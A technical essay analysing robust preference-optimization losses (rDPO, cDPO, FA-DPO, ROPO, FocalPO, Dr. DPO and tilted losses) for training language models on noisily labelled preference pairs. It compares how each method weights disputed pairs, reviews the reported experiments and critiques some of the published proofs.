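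DPO could get some of this speed from a higher learning rate. At a margin of 0, rDPO's weight is DPO's weight times 1/(1 − 2ε), so the first steps differ only by that factor. (Adam, a common optimizer, rescales gradients and would cancel most of that difference.) Later in training, the weights differ by more than a constant factor, because DPO's weight on well-fitted pairs approaches 0 while rDPO's stays above ε/(1 − 2ε).

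The rDPO loss also varies widely around its average. For a pair with margin m, the random flip gives the loss a standard deviation of |m| · √(ε(1 − ε)) / (1 − 2ε). At a margin of 3, this is 2.0 with 20% of labels flipped and 7.3 with 40%, while the clean loss it estimates is only 0.05. The estimate is useful only if the noise averages out over many similar pairs.

Preference datasets may not contain similar pairs to offset a flipped one. Huang, Sharma and Mao point out that a prompt usually appears only once or a few times. When nothing offsets a pair, rDPO keeps raising its margin m without limit, because L(m) goes to 0 as m grows but −εm/(1 − 2ε) keeps falling, so the loss has no lower bound. Suppose D is a flipped pair of this kind. DPO pushes it with less and less force as the margin rises. cDPO stops at a probability of 0.8 for the wrong answer, which is bad but limited. rDPO keeps pushing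 with a weight of at least 0.33. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) proves a similar result for classifiers and considers smoothing safer when an example appears only a few times, because loss correction leads the model to memorize the example's one label.

If the share of labels that differ from the majority in a group of similar pairs is smaller than the ε the developer chose, the group's average rDPO loss falls without limit as the model grows more confident, even if the group is large. *Label Noise* (2023) suggests a general remedy for corrected losses, which is to set a floor on the training loss at the lowest value a model can reach without fitting the errors. If preferences are unanimous and 20% of labels are flipped, that floor is 0.50 for the DPO loss.

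### What the guarantee costs

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in rDPO's parameters shrinks in proportion to

1/(1 − 2ε) · √(d/n)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. The rate in n is the same as for DPO on clean data. The flips cost a constant factor, and matching DPO's accuracy on clean labels takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs:

| Flip rate ε | Error, relative to clean labels | Pairs needed, relative to clean labels |
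|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 1.67 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 5 | 25 |

At the rates that seem plausible for real datasets, this is affordable. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends an ε between 0.05 and 0.2 in practice.

The simpler version of the bound holds for log-linear models, in which only a final layer of weights changes, when the responses in the data cover the feature space well. For neural networks, the bound has an extra term that more data doesn't remove. The proof also assumes that the parameters and the model's scores stay within fixed limits. This assumption rules out the runaway margins described above, but ordinary DPO training doesn't enforce these limits.

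### The tests in the rDPO paper

The first test uses film reviews from the IMDb website. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues took the opening 20 tokens of each review and had GPT-2 Large, already fine-tuned on such reviews, write four continuations. A sentiment classifier scored them and served as the true reward. The team kept pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, trained on 10,000 of them, and reversed each label with probability 0.4. The average reward of the trained models' reviews was:

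| Method | After 200 steps | After 400 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The order at the end matches the theory. With 40% of labels flipped and no other disagreement, DPO should settle at a probability of 0.60 for the better review and cDPO at 0.52, which is barely a preference, while rDPO should keep raising that probability toward 1.

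These conditions are close to ideal for rDPO. The flips were random at a single rate that the team knew, and one simple rule explained all the true labels, so correct pairs could offset the flipped ones. A lower β might also have helped plain DPO by letting it move further from the reference model for the same small margin. Because the reward measured only sentiment, a model that repeated the same praise in every review would also have scored well.

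The team also used the two corrections to train reward models for RLHF, where smoothing did help. The final language model scored 0.78 with the plain loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased loss.

For a test on real labels, they used HH-RLHF without adding flips. They tried rDPO with ε at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, found that 0.1 gave the best results on part of the test set, and used 0.1 for cDPO as well. A language model then judged each trained model's answers against the preferred answers in the dataset. The improvements in win rate over the starting model were:

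| Method | GPT-2 Large | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 24.3% | 51.2% |

An ε of 0.1 fits the earlier guess that 10–20% of the labels in such a dataset are wrong. But it changes DPO very little. D's share of the weight, for instance, would fall from 41% to 38%. Choosing ε for rDPO and then giving cDPO the same value favors rDPO somewhat, and it's hard to say how much of a 2-point or 5-point lead would remain if both methods were tuned equally. The results are encouraging for rDPO, though much less decisive than the IMDb test.

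### When nobody knows the flip rate

Anyone using rDPO has to choose ε. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used training tool, lists rDPO as the "robust" loss, for which the user supplies a flip probability between 0 and 0.5. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation. This can work even if the held-out labels also contain flips, because random flips at a single rate lower every model's measured accuracy without changing the models' order, at least when true accuracy is above one half.

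However, cross-validation can't distinguish a flipped label from a correct label that reflects a minority preference. If 25% of people really do prefer the blunt answer and no label is wrong, rDPO with ε = 0.1 settles at a probability of 0.81 for the cautious answer instead of 0.75. With ε = 0.2 it settles at 0.92, and with ε = 0.25 it treats the whole minority as noise and moves toward 1. Setting ε too low is safer because it leaves some of the bias in place, whereas setting it too high creates certainty that the data don't support.

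A constant flip rate is doubtful, as Pan and colleagues argued. *RE-PO*, which proposes another robust method, attributes label noise to varying expertise, inconsistent instructions and low-effort or even hostile feedback, none of which would spread errors evenly. Suppose annotators flip 5% of the labels on easy prompts and 35% on hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. An ε of 0.2 matches the average rate but is too high for the easy prompts and too low for the hard ones. If the true preference is unanimous, rDPO's loss then has no lower bound on the easy prompts, and on the hard ones it is minimized at a preference probability of 0.75 instead of 1.

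Huang, Sharma and Mao let the smoothing rate ε vary with the model's confidence. They group pairs by how far p is from 0.5, count how often the labels in each group contradict the model, and use that frequency as the group's ε. A pair at p = 0.95 and one at p = 0.05 are in the same group, so this method doesn't target badly fitted pairs either. If the model's confidence matched those frequencies, pairs A and B would have almost no weight and D would have about two thirds of the total.

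Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip rate for each pair. Their method, Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), trains a small logistic model alongside the language model. Its inputs are the lengths of the two responses, the probabilities the language model assigns them, and the size of the margin. Xu, Ye and colleagues reason that long or convoluted responses tire annotators and cause more mistakes. None of the inputs depends on which response the annotator chose.

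FA-DPO also changes the loss, using the exact negative log-likelihood, −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)], which cDPO only approximates. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues reject this loss because its average over the flips differs from the clean DPO loss. But Xu, Ye and colleagues show that, given the right flip rates and enough data, it has its minimum in the same place as the clean loss. The FA-DPO loss also has a lower bound. Researchers call this approach forward correction, and *Label Noise* reports that it generally does slightly better than backward correction.

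The gradient weight is now

(1 − 2ε)p(1 − p) / [(1 − 2ε)p + ε]

which goes to 0 as p does. At ε = 0.2, the weights for A, B, C and D are 0.09, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.12, and D's share drops to 14%. The weight has a simple meaning. The model gives D's labeled winner a 5% chance of being the better response. Taking the label into account, with a 20% chance that it is flipped, Bayes' rule raises that to 17%. The weight is the difference of 12 points. So the same assumption about random flips can justify giving D the largest weight or one of the smallest, depending on whether the loss uses the model's own opinion to judge the label. If that opinion is wrong because D is hard, the forward loss is slow to correct it.

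When the estimated flip rate for a pair exceeds one half, the weight turns negative and FA-DPO trains toward the opposite label. The method therefore depends on accurate estimates, but its theory is circular, because the proof that the language model reaches the right solution assumes accurate flip rates, and the proof that the flip rates converge assumes an accurate language model. In practice, the method first trains the flip model on what the language model has learned early in training, then alternates between the two. On one dataset with 20% of labels flipped, skipping that first stage cut accuracy from 97–99% to 77–85%.

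Xu, Ye and colleagues tested FA-DPO by flipping labels according to a rule based on features of the responses. With 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback flipped, the small model Pythia-1B ranked 71% of clean test pairs correctly after FA-DPO, 52% after DPO and 48% after rDPO. On HH Golden, a version of HH-RLHF with clearer winners, it ranked 99% correctly after FA-DPO and 59% after DPO. But the rule flipped every pair that scored above a threshold, and the scores closely tracked the average length of the two responses, which FA-DPO's flip model had access to. Once the flip model has learned such a rule, FA-DPO can reverse the flips. FA-DPO did slightly better on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped than with 10%, which fits that explanation. An annotator's lapses of attention would be much harder to predict.

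Without added flips, FA-DPO ranked 73% of the UltraFeedback test pairs correctly, against 68% for DPO. Both methods' answers beat the starting model's about 67% of the time. Some of the natural errors may be predictable from length, probability and margin, but correcting for them did not make the answers better. A flip rate also does not account for pairs with no true winner. *PLC-DPO* (2026) accounts for them by using the margin to estimate the probabilities that a label is clean, that it is flipped and that the pair is a tie.

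## The case for suppressing pairs the model disputes

FA-DPO gives pair D a small weight because the model's preference conflicts with D's label. ROPO, by Liang and colleagues, relies on the same kind of conflict but does not estimate a flip rate. When the model strongly favors the labeled loser, ROPO treats the label as uncertain and reduces the pair's effect on training.

The argument assumes that the model has learned something from the other labels. Suppose p is a fair estimate of the chance that the labeled winner is really better, made without looking at this pair's label, and that a share ε of labels flip at random. By Bayes' rule, the label is more likely wrong than right whenever p is below ε. At the 20% flip rate used in the FA-DPO example, D's label is probably wrong, while C's, at p = 0.27, is probably correct. At a flip rate of 1%, D's label has an 83% chance of being correct.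 The case for suppression is therefore strong when the data are noisy and the model is well trained, but weak when the data are clean or when a low p only means that the model hasn't learned to rank the pair yet.

### A weight that rises and then falls

ROPO's gradient weight is

4α/(1 + α)² · (1 − p)(1 + αp)

where α, which is at least 1, sets how cautious the method is. The fraction in front only scales the formula so that the highest weight is 1. As the model's disagreement with a label grows, the weight rises, peaks at p = (α − 1)/(2α), and then falls. Liang and colleagues used α = 14 in their main experiments. This puts the peak at p = 0.46, and the weight falls to a quarter of its peak as p approaches 0.

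| Pair | p | DPO weight | ROPO weight | Share under DPO | Share under ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 5% | 15% |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 22% | 38% |
| C | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 32% | 33% |
| D | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 41% | 15% |

D now counts about as much as A, the pair the model fits best. Integrating the weight gives the loss:

ROPO loss = 4α/(1 + α)² · [−log p + α · σ(−m)]

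This is the DPO loss plus α times σ(−m), which equals 1 − p and so never exceeds 1. The DPO term keeps D's weight from falling to zero.

Every pair starts training at p = 0.5, where ROPO's weight is within 1% of its peak. ROPO reduces the weight of a pair with a flipped label only after training on similar, correctly labeled pairs has lowered its p. If the dataset contains no such pairs, ROPO fits the flipped label at close to full strength, much as DPO does.

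Statisticians call a method "redescending" if a data point's influence falls back to zero as the point becomes more extreme. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proposes Hölder-DPO, which replaces the KL divergence behind DPO's objective with a more robust measure, and presents it as the first DPO method with a proof of this property. ROPO doesn't redescend fully because its weight stops falling at a quarter of its peak, although the weight from σ(−m) alone, p(1 − p), does go to zero.

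### Why σ(−m) tolerates random flips

The values of σ(−m) for a label and for its reverse always add up to 1. Let s be the value on the true label, so that 1 − s is the value on the flipped one. The average over random flips is

(1 − ε)s + ε(1 − s) = (1 − 2ε)s + ε

The flips multiply the loss by one constant and add another. As long as ε is below one half, neither constant changes which model has the lowest loss, so the developer doesn't need to know ε. rDPO achieves something similar only if the developer supplies the right value of ε. The flips do shrink the average gradient, which at ε = 0.4 is a fifth of its size on clean labels.

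The flip rate can even vary between kinds of prompts, if it stays below one half for each kind and the model is flexible enough to fit them separately. The mix of easy and hard prompts that misled rDPO would then cause no error at the optimum. But if annotators share a bias that reverses most labels for some kind of prompt, σ(−m) drives the model toward certainty in the wrong answer. In the 2025 version of the ROPO paper, Liang and colleagues added four noise settings meant to be more practical than random flips, and reported that ROPO beat its competitors in all of them.

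*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies the general condition that ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) is constant. Its method, SymPO, trains only on losses that meet this condition, without a DPO term. Differentiating the condition shows that such a loss gives pairs at −m and +m the same weight, so it can suppress D only by equally suppressing pairs that the model fits well.

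A loss can tolerate random flips without suppressing disputed pairs. The "unhinged" loss, 1 − m, also meets the condition, and it gives every pair the same weight. In practice, though, bounded losses seem to work better. Nishimori and colleagues trained a small network on pairs of handwritten digits in which the higher digit usually won. With 40% of labels flipped, the network ranked 69% of test pairs correctly using the bounded loss σ(−m), 62% using the unhinged loss and 58% using DPO's logistic loss. With no added flips, it reached only 78% using the unhinged loss, against about 90% using either of the other two.

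### A 60–40 preference becomes near-certainty

For a given share of people who prefer an answer, the average of σ(−m) is linear in the probability that the model gives that answer, so it is lowest when that probability is either 0 or 1. Liang and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3.4 that the model minimizing this term gives a probability of 1 to whichever answer more than half of people prefer, whether the split is 60–40 or 99–1.

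The DPO term in ROPO softens this result. Setting the derivative of the full loss to zero gives the probability at which training settles:

| Share of labels for an answer | DPO | σ(−m) alone | ROPO, α = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.55 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1 | 0.99 |

Besides the possible benefit on clean data, Liang and colleagues keep some DPO loss because its softer probabilities could "potentially avoid discrimination against minorities". The protection is slight at α = 14. In the example of cautious and blunt answers, the model settles at a probability of 0.97 for the cautious one. That is nearly right if the 25% of labels favoring the blunt answer are mistakes, but if those labels are honest opinions, the model almost ignores a quarter of the users.

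A lower α protects minority preferences better. A 60–40 split settles at 0.80 with α = 6 and at 0.94 with α = 30, the other two values tried. Lower values did better on dialogue and higher values did better on summarization, which Liang and colleagues attribute partly to summarization being more objective. This would be expected if more of the disagreement is real in dialogue than in summarization.

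Nishimori and colleagues prove that a reward function only has to rank responses in the right order for RLHF to produce a model that earns more true reward, on average, than the reference model. This is a fair answer to the worry that σ(−m) loses information about how strong a preference is, though the guaranteed improvement could be arbitrarily small. The result doesn't help the minority, because the proof assumes that the response most people prefer has the higher true reward.

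### Dropping pairs and replacing them

ROPO also removes pairs. It chooses the model and the set of pairs to keep that together minimize the average loss, whereas KLDPO chooses the pair weights that maximize the loss. For a given model, this means keeping the pairs with the lowest losses, so ROPO alternates between training and dropping the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. These are the 20% with the lowest p, because both terms of the loss fall as p rises.

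The method drops 20% of pairs regardless of how many labels are wrong. If 10% are wrong, at least half of the dropped pairs have correct labels. In one test on Reddit summaries, 60% of the pairs with the highest ROPO loss were flipped, so the other 40% were dropped unnecessarily. Liang and colleagues found that dropping 20% or 30% worked better than dropping 10%, and they recommend 20% because a higher rate risks discarding a lot of good data. They attribute the result to noise levels of 20–30% in preference data, citing Gao, Alon and Metzler, whose figures mostly measure disagreement.

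Filtering also undermines the protection that the DPO term gives to minorities. In a dataset where every prompt has the 75–25 split, the worst-fitting 20% of pairs would all carry minority labels. Dropping them leaves 75 majority labels for every 5 minority ones, and the model then settles above 0.99.

Liang and colleagues raise the related concern that a useful prompt, such as one written to reduce occupational discrimination in a model, might be discarded because its label was wrong. For each discarded prompt, they have the model write three new responses and pair each with both original responses, always labeling the original as the winner. They add the pair with the lowest loss of these six to the dataset. They argue that labeling the model's own responses as losers suppresses harmful content in them and makes its output more diverse. But the method doesn't check that the original response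 is better, and one of the two originals may have been the bad answer in a correctly labeled pair.

To see what each part contributes, Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The win rates were:

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.60 | 86.21 | 82.67 |
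| ROPO loss alone | 89.19 | 87.58 | 86.34 |
| With filtering | 89.44 | 88.20 | 88.07 |
| With filtering and resampling | 91.06 | 88.63 | 87.70 |

With 40% of labels flipped, the loss accounts for 3.7 points of the gain over DPO and filtering for 1.7, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part. Resampling helps most with no added flips and lowers the score by 0.4 points at 40%. The test has only 805 prompts, so chance can easily move these scores by a point.

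With no added flips, the ROPO loss alone scored 1.4 points below DPO, possibly because it suppressed pairs that were hard but correct. The training setups may also have differed, since DPO's 90.60 is the published score of Zephyr-7B-β, which another team trained. Nishimori and colleagues ran both losses on Llama-3.2-3B, without filtering or resampling. On UltraFeedback with no added flips, the ROPO loss won 62.9% of comparisons and DPO 60.3%. On HH-RLHF the figures were 86.3% and 84.5%. ROPO's loss therefore may not hurt performance on ordinary data, at least when a single AI judge decides which answers are better, though that test wouldn't show whether the model had stopped serving a minority.

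### FocalPO: when pushing harder doesn't work

*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason to reduce D's weight, one that applies even if D's label is correct. It cites Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), who found that DPO rarely corrects pairs the model ranked wrongly before training, although it gives these pairs the most weight. If so, DPO puts much of its weight on pairs it is unlikely to correct, and it may be better to put more on pairs the model can already rank correctly.

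Focal loss, a method from computer vision, multiplies the ordinary loss by (1 − p)^γ so that training concentrates on hard examples. FocalPO does the reverse and multiplies the DPO loss by p^γ:

FocalPO loss = −p^γ · log p

The factor p^γ depends on the model too, so its own derivative enters the gradient. The full weight is

p^γ · (1 − p) · (1 + γ log p)

When p is below e^(−1/γ), the last factor is negative and training pushes the model further away from the recorded label. Liu and colleagues set γ to 0.05, which puts the threshold at a p of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, or a margin of about −20. They trained Mistral-7B with β = 0.01, so the log probability ratio would have to favor the loser by about 2,000 units to reach that threshold. The sign change therefore doesn't matter at their setting, but it limits how far anyone can raise γ. At γ = 0.5 the threshold is 0.14, and FocalPO would train pair D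 toward the opposite label. At γ = 1 it would do the same to pair C.

FocalPO changes the weights much less than its description suggests. At γ = 0.05, the four example pairs get weights of 0.12, 0.47, 0.64 and 0.69. D still has the largest weight, and its share falls only from 41% to 36%. By the formula, the weight peaks at a p of about 0.1, where the margin is −2.2, although Liu and colleagues describe it as highest for margins near zero.

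It did well on two sets of chat prompts with AI judges, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard:

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 47.5 | 48.2 | 33.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, FocalPO | 49.8 | 54.7 | 34.6 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 18.6 | 20.6 | 16.4 |
| Mistral-7B, FocalPO | 20.1 | 22.5 | 17.1 |

The largest gain, 6.5 points, appears only after adjusting for length, so FocalPO's answers were probably shorter. Liu and colleagues also tried the opposite factor, (1 − p) with an exponent of 1, which emphasizes misranked pairs, and it did worse than DPO. This factor is a stronger change than the one they made in the other direction, though it raises D's share to only 46%.

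Liu and colleagues didn't flip any labels. In the Llama runs, ArmoRM chose the winners, as it did in the KLDPO tests, so the gains can't come from resisting wrong labels. The gains fit the idea that trying to correct pairs the model misranks is wasted effort, but KLDPO also beat DPO while giving such pairs far more weight. The two teams used different data and benchmarks, and each compared its method with a DPO run that may have had problems. A change of five points in D's share also seems too small to explain a gain of 6.5 points, so something else about the training may be responsible.

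### When the model is wrong and the labels are right

Developers train on preferences to change what a model favors, so the pairs it disputes are often the ones it can learn from. Giving the model's preferences more weight than the labels may reinforce its errors. In the earlier math example, a model that has learned to favor long answers disputes the label on the correct short one, and suppressing that pair helps preserve the bias.

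How serious this is depends on the method. Under the loss σ(−m), labels for and against an answer have equal weight at any given margin, so the model always ends up favoring the answer that most labels favor, whatever probability it started with, though this can take a long time. Suppose the model gives an answer a 5% probability and three quarters of the labels favor it. The net push toward that answer is 0.02 under σ(−m) and 0.70 under DPO. ROPO's DPO term restores much of the push, bringing it to about half of what the same labels would produce if the model gave the answer a 50% probability. ROPO's loss therefore slows the correction of the model's errors but doesn't prevent it.

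Filtering is more dangerous because a discarded pair has no effect on training. If the model's bias puts the short correct answers among the worst-fitting 20% of pairs, the model may never learn from them. Resampling is a partial remedy, since the new labels count against the model's own responses. But ROPO picks the candidate with the lowest loss, which is the one the model already fits best. ROPO also needs no outside model to judge the data, which Liang and colleagues consider an advantage because it saves computation, but this leaves no independent source to correct the model's bias.

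*Keep the Best, Forget the Rest* (2026) also filters out the hardest and most ambiguous pairs. Zhu, Shi and colleagues reason that when the reference model matches human preferences poorly, such pairs can dominate the gradient and make the trained model generalize worse. That may be true, but the same mismatch makes the reference model unreliable for choosing which pairs to drop.

A better reply uses information about annotators. *RE-PO* estimates the probability that each label is correct and uses it to weight the pair, while also estimating how reliable each annotator is. D's label is probably wrong if it came from someone who errs 20% of the time, but if it came from someone who errs 1% of the time, the pair keeps most of its weight even though the model favors the other response. The reliability estimates still depend on the model's probabilities. The proof that *RE-PO* recovers the true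 reliabilities assumes that these probabilities are perfectly calibrated, which a biased model's are not.

Some evidence suggests that self-confirmation doesn't ruin training overall. On Reddit summaries with 40% of labels flipped, Llama-2-7B's win rate rose from 71% after two epochs of ROPO to 79% after three, while DPO's fell from 35% to 34%. If the model had mainly been reinforcing its own mistakes, another round of training and filtering should have made it worse. ROPO could still have preserved a narrow bias that doesn't show up in an average over many prompts. A direct test would train a model with a known bias on correct labels that contradict it, then measure how much of the bias remains under DPO and under ROPO. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tried this.

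## Dr. DPO, optimistic weighting and two meanings of robust

Dr. DPO, short for Distributionally Robustifying DPO, starts from the same theory as KLDPO. But KLDPO gives disputed pairs more weight, while Dr. DPO gives them less, much as ROPO does. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) presents Dr. DPO as training against the worst case among nearby distributions of pairs, meant to protect DPO from wrong labels. However, its formula uses the most favorable nearby distribution.

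### Maximizing likelihood instead of loss

Wu and colleagues keep DRO's maximum over nearby distributions but apply it to log p, the log-likelihood of the recorded label, instead of the loss:

max over P within distance η′ of the data of the average log p under P

The DPO loss is −log p, so the distribution with the highest average log p has the lowest average loss. Training then looks for the model that raises this best value further. In terms of losses, the whole problem is

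min over models of [ min over P in the set of the average loss under P ]

whereas KLDPO has a maximum inside the brackets.

The rest follows KLDPO's derivation, with log p in place of the loss and β′ in place of τ:

log pᵢ − β′(log(n·wᵢ) + 1) − μ = 0, so wᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/β′)

Putting these probabilities back into the objective and dropping a constant gives the loss:

Dr. DPO loss = −β′ log [average of p^(1/β′)]

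In the published proof, the distance term has a plus sign where it should have a minus sign. The plus sign would make the weights proportional to 1/p^(1/β′), as in KLDPO, but the final formula and the code both use the optimistic weighting.

Wu and colleagues know that they are maximizing something other than a loss. In an appendix, they describe the quantity that DRO maximizes as "traditionally a loss, but varies in different applications", and they compare their maximization to the step in RLHF that maximizes reward near the reference model. But in that step the developer is choosing a better model, not guarding against an adversary, so the comparison supports calling Dr. DPO a search for the best case.

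### What the weights do to the four pairs

The new factor multiplies DPO's own weight, so a pair's full gradient weight is proportional to p^(1/β′)(1 − p). As the model assigns a lower probability p to the labeled preference, p^(1/β′) falls and 1 − p rises. Their product peaks at p = 1/(1 + β′).

| Setting | A (p = 0.88) | B (p = 0.50) | C (p = 0.27) | D (p = 0.05) | Weight peaks at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
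| Plain DPO | 5% | 22% | 32% | 41% | p = 0 |
| β′ = 2 | 11% | 34% | 36% | 20% | p = 0.33 |
| β′ = 1 | 18% | 42% | 33% | 8% | p = 0.50 |
| β′ = 0.5 | 34% | 46% | 19% | 1% | p = 0.67 |
| β′ = 0.1 | 99% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | p = 0.91 |

Wu and colleagues recommend β′ = 1 as a default. The weight is then proportional to p(1 − p), and D's share falls from 41% to 8%. The largest share goes to B, at p = 0.5, which is where a well-trained model should put an ambiguous pair. That's an odd place to concentrate training, because the label on a near-tie is close to random. But a hard pair also passes through p = 0.5 while the model learns it, so some of this weight is useful.

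To illustrate the method, Wu and colleagues take a clean pair with log p = −0.1 and a flipped pair with log p = −1. At β′ = 0.1, the clean pair gets a weight of 2 and the flipped pair gets 0, so the weighted sum of log p rises from −1.1 to −0.2. This reweighting lowers the loss, because a higher log-likelihood means a lower loss, yet they describe it as "qualifying as a worst-case distribution". The worst case would put all the weight on the flipped pair, for a sum of −2.

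The example is also more favorable to Dr. DPO than the default setting, β′ = 1, where the two weights are 1.42 and 0.58. After multiplying by 1 − p, the flipped pair still supplies 73% of the gradient weight, compared with 87% under plain DPO. The formula has no information about which label is wrong, so a correctly labeled hard pair with log p = −1 would get the same weight as the flipped one.

### Why the default setting tolerates random flips

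At its default of β′ = 1, the Dr. DPO loss is −log of the average p. Minimizing it maximizes the average p and so minimizes the average of σ(−m), which equals 1 − p. Over a full dataset, Dr. DPO therefore has the same best model as the symmetric loss inside ROPO, and random flips at any rate below one half don't change that model. This is a better argument for Dr. DPO than the worst-case argument, but Dr. DPO also shares the drawback of σ(−m), which is that any majority among the labels, however small, pushes the model's predicted preference to certainty.

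The equivalence is exact only when the average runs over the whole dataset. In the published code, it runs over the losses in the current batch, so a pair's weight depends on the other pairs in that batch. With a single pair in the batch, −β′ log p^(1/β′) equals −log p, and Dr. DPO becomes plain DPO. The same happens when a batch is spread over many processors with one pair on each, unless the code first gathers the losses. The first training step is also identical to DPO's, because every pair starts at p = 0.5 and gets a weight of 1.

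Settings below 1 are riskier. Suppose 75% of the labels on a large set of similar prompts favor the cautious answer, and let q be the probability that the model gives it. The net push toward the cautious answer is proportional to

0.75 · q^(1/β′ − 1) − 0.25 · (1 − q)^(1/β′ − 1)

At β′ = 1 both powers equal 1 and the push is always positive, so the model eventually favors the answer that most labels prefer. At β′ = 0.5 the push is negative whenever q is below 0.25, and training then drives the model further toward the answer that most labels reject. At β′ = 0.1 this happens whenever q is below 0.47. Wu and colleagues report that the best β′ falls as more labels are flipped, but a low β′ is also most dangerous when many labels are flipped. With 40% of labels flipped, the threshold at β′ = 0.5 rises to 0.40. Since q starts at 0.5 for every pair, it would first have to drift below the threshold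 as the model learns from other prompts. This could happen if the model has learned to favor long answers and the short answer is right.

### One formula for both methods

KLDPO and Dr. DPO belong to a single family of losses:

tilted loss = (1/t) log [average of exp(t · loss)]

Setting t = 1/τ gives KLDPO with a fixed temperature τ, and setting t = −1/β′ gives Dr. DPO. As t approaches 0 from either side, the formula approaches the ordinary average, which is plain DPO. Statisticians have long used exponential tilting to shift distributions. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2020) proposed it as a general way to train machine learning models, with t as an adjustable parameter.

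A longer paper, *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021), analyzes the effect of the tilt parameter t. Each example's weight is proportional to exp(t · loss), which for DPO equals 1/p^t. A very large positive t leaves only the highest loss in the data, and a very large negative t leaves only the lowest. For small t, the tilted loss is about the average loss plus t/2 times the variance of the losses. Fitting some examples much worse than others therefore raises the tilted loss when t is positive and lowers it when t is negative. With a negative t, a model can reach a lower tilted loss by fitting most pairs very well and a few poorly.

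Changing t has the same effect on the large set of similar prompts with a 75–25 split, where training settles at odds of 3^(1/(1+t)) to 1 for the majority's answer for any t above −1. The table also gives the tilted loss of the four example pairs.

| t | Method | Tilted loss of the four pairs | Probability of the majority's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | KLDPO, τ = 0.1 | 2.91 | 0.52 |
| 1 | KLDPO, τ = 1 | 1.94 | 0.63 |
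| 0 | Plain DPO | 1.30 | 0.75 |
| −0.5 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| −1 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.86 | 1 |
| −2 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 0.5 | 0.65 | 1, or 0 if it falls below 0.25 |

Li and colleagues show that for positive t the tilted loss equals a worst-case average with a penalty on distance from the data, which is the DRO problem. For negative t, the same identity holds with a minimum in place of the maximum. If the individual losses are strongly convex, the tilted loss is too for positive t, but it may not be for negative t. Jiang and Xie (2024), in *On Tractability, Complexity, and Mixed-Integer Convex Programming Representability of Distributionally Favorable Optimization*, identify the possible loss of convexity as the main difficulty with best-case problems in general. Training a language model isn't a convex problem anyway, so the practical drawback is mostly the extra wrong solution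 in the last row.

Researchers who use tilted losses call only one sign of the tilt t robust. Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, associate negative t with robustness to outliers and positive t with fairness. When they tested both in a version that learns from one example at a time, negative t suppressed adversarial outliers in a regression, and positive t improved detection of a minority class with little loss of precision. In these terms, Dr. DPO is the robust method and KLDPO is the fair one. But the team knew in advance which task had corrupted data and which had a neglected minority, while someone looking at pair D doesn't know which case applies.

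### A floor presented as a ceiling

The tilted loss never decreases as t rises, so the Dr. DPO loss is never higher than the average DPO loss on the same pairs. For the four pairs, the average DPO loss is 1.30 and the Dr. DPO loss at β′ = 1 is 0.86. The lower value is not evidence of a better model, because the formula gives less weight to the pairs that the model fits badly.

This is a problem for Wu and colleagues' guarantee. Their Theorem 4.2 states that, with high probability, the loss under any distribution within distance η′ of the data is at most the Dr. DPO loss plus a correction for sample size. They suggest treating that distribution as the "ideal" one, in which every pair is correctly ranked. If the theorem held, a low Dr. DPO loss would imply a low loss on clean labels.

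The simplest test is the training distribution, which is at distance zero and so belongs to every such set. For a huge dataset with a quarter of its pairs at each of the four margins, the theorem implies that the average loss, 1.30, is at most the Dr. DPO loss, 0.86, plus a correction that vanishes as the data grow. This is false. The proof has the log-likelihood where the loss should be, and an upper bound on the log-likelihood gives a lower bound on the loss. The correct result is that every distribution's average loss is at least the Dr. DPO loss minus β′ times its distance from the data. The correction has a related problem, since it is proportional to the highest possible log p, which can't exceed zero, and so it never adds anything to the bound.

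The stated inequality does hold for some distributions. At β′ = 1, the distribution that Dr. DPO selects from the four pairs is at a distance of 0.294 from the data. Removing any one pair and weighting the other three equally gives a distance of log(4/3), or 0.288, so all such distributions are within the same radius. If D, the pair the model fits worst, has a flipped label and the ideal dataset leaves it out, the average loss on A, B and C is 0.71. This is below 0.86, so the inequality holds. If C's label is flipped instead and D is correct but hard, the average loss on A, B and D is 1.29, and the inequality fails.

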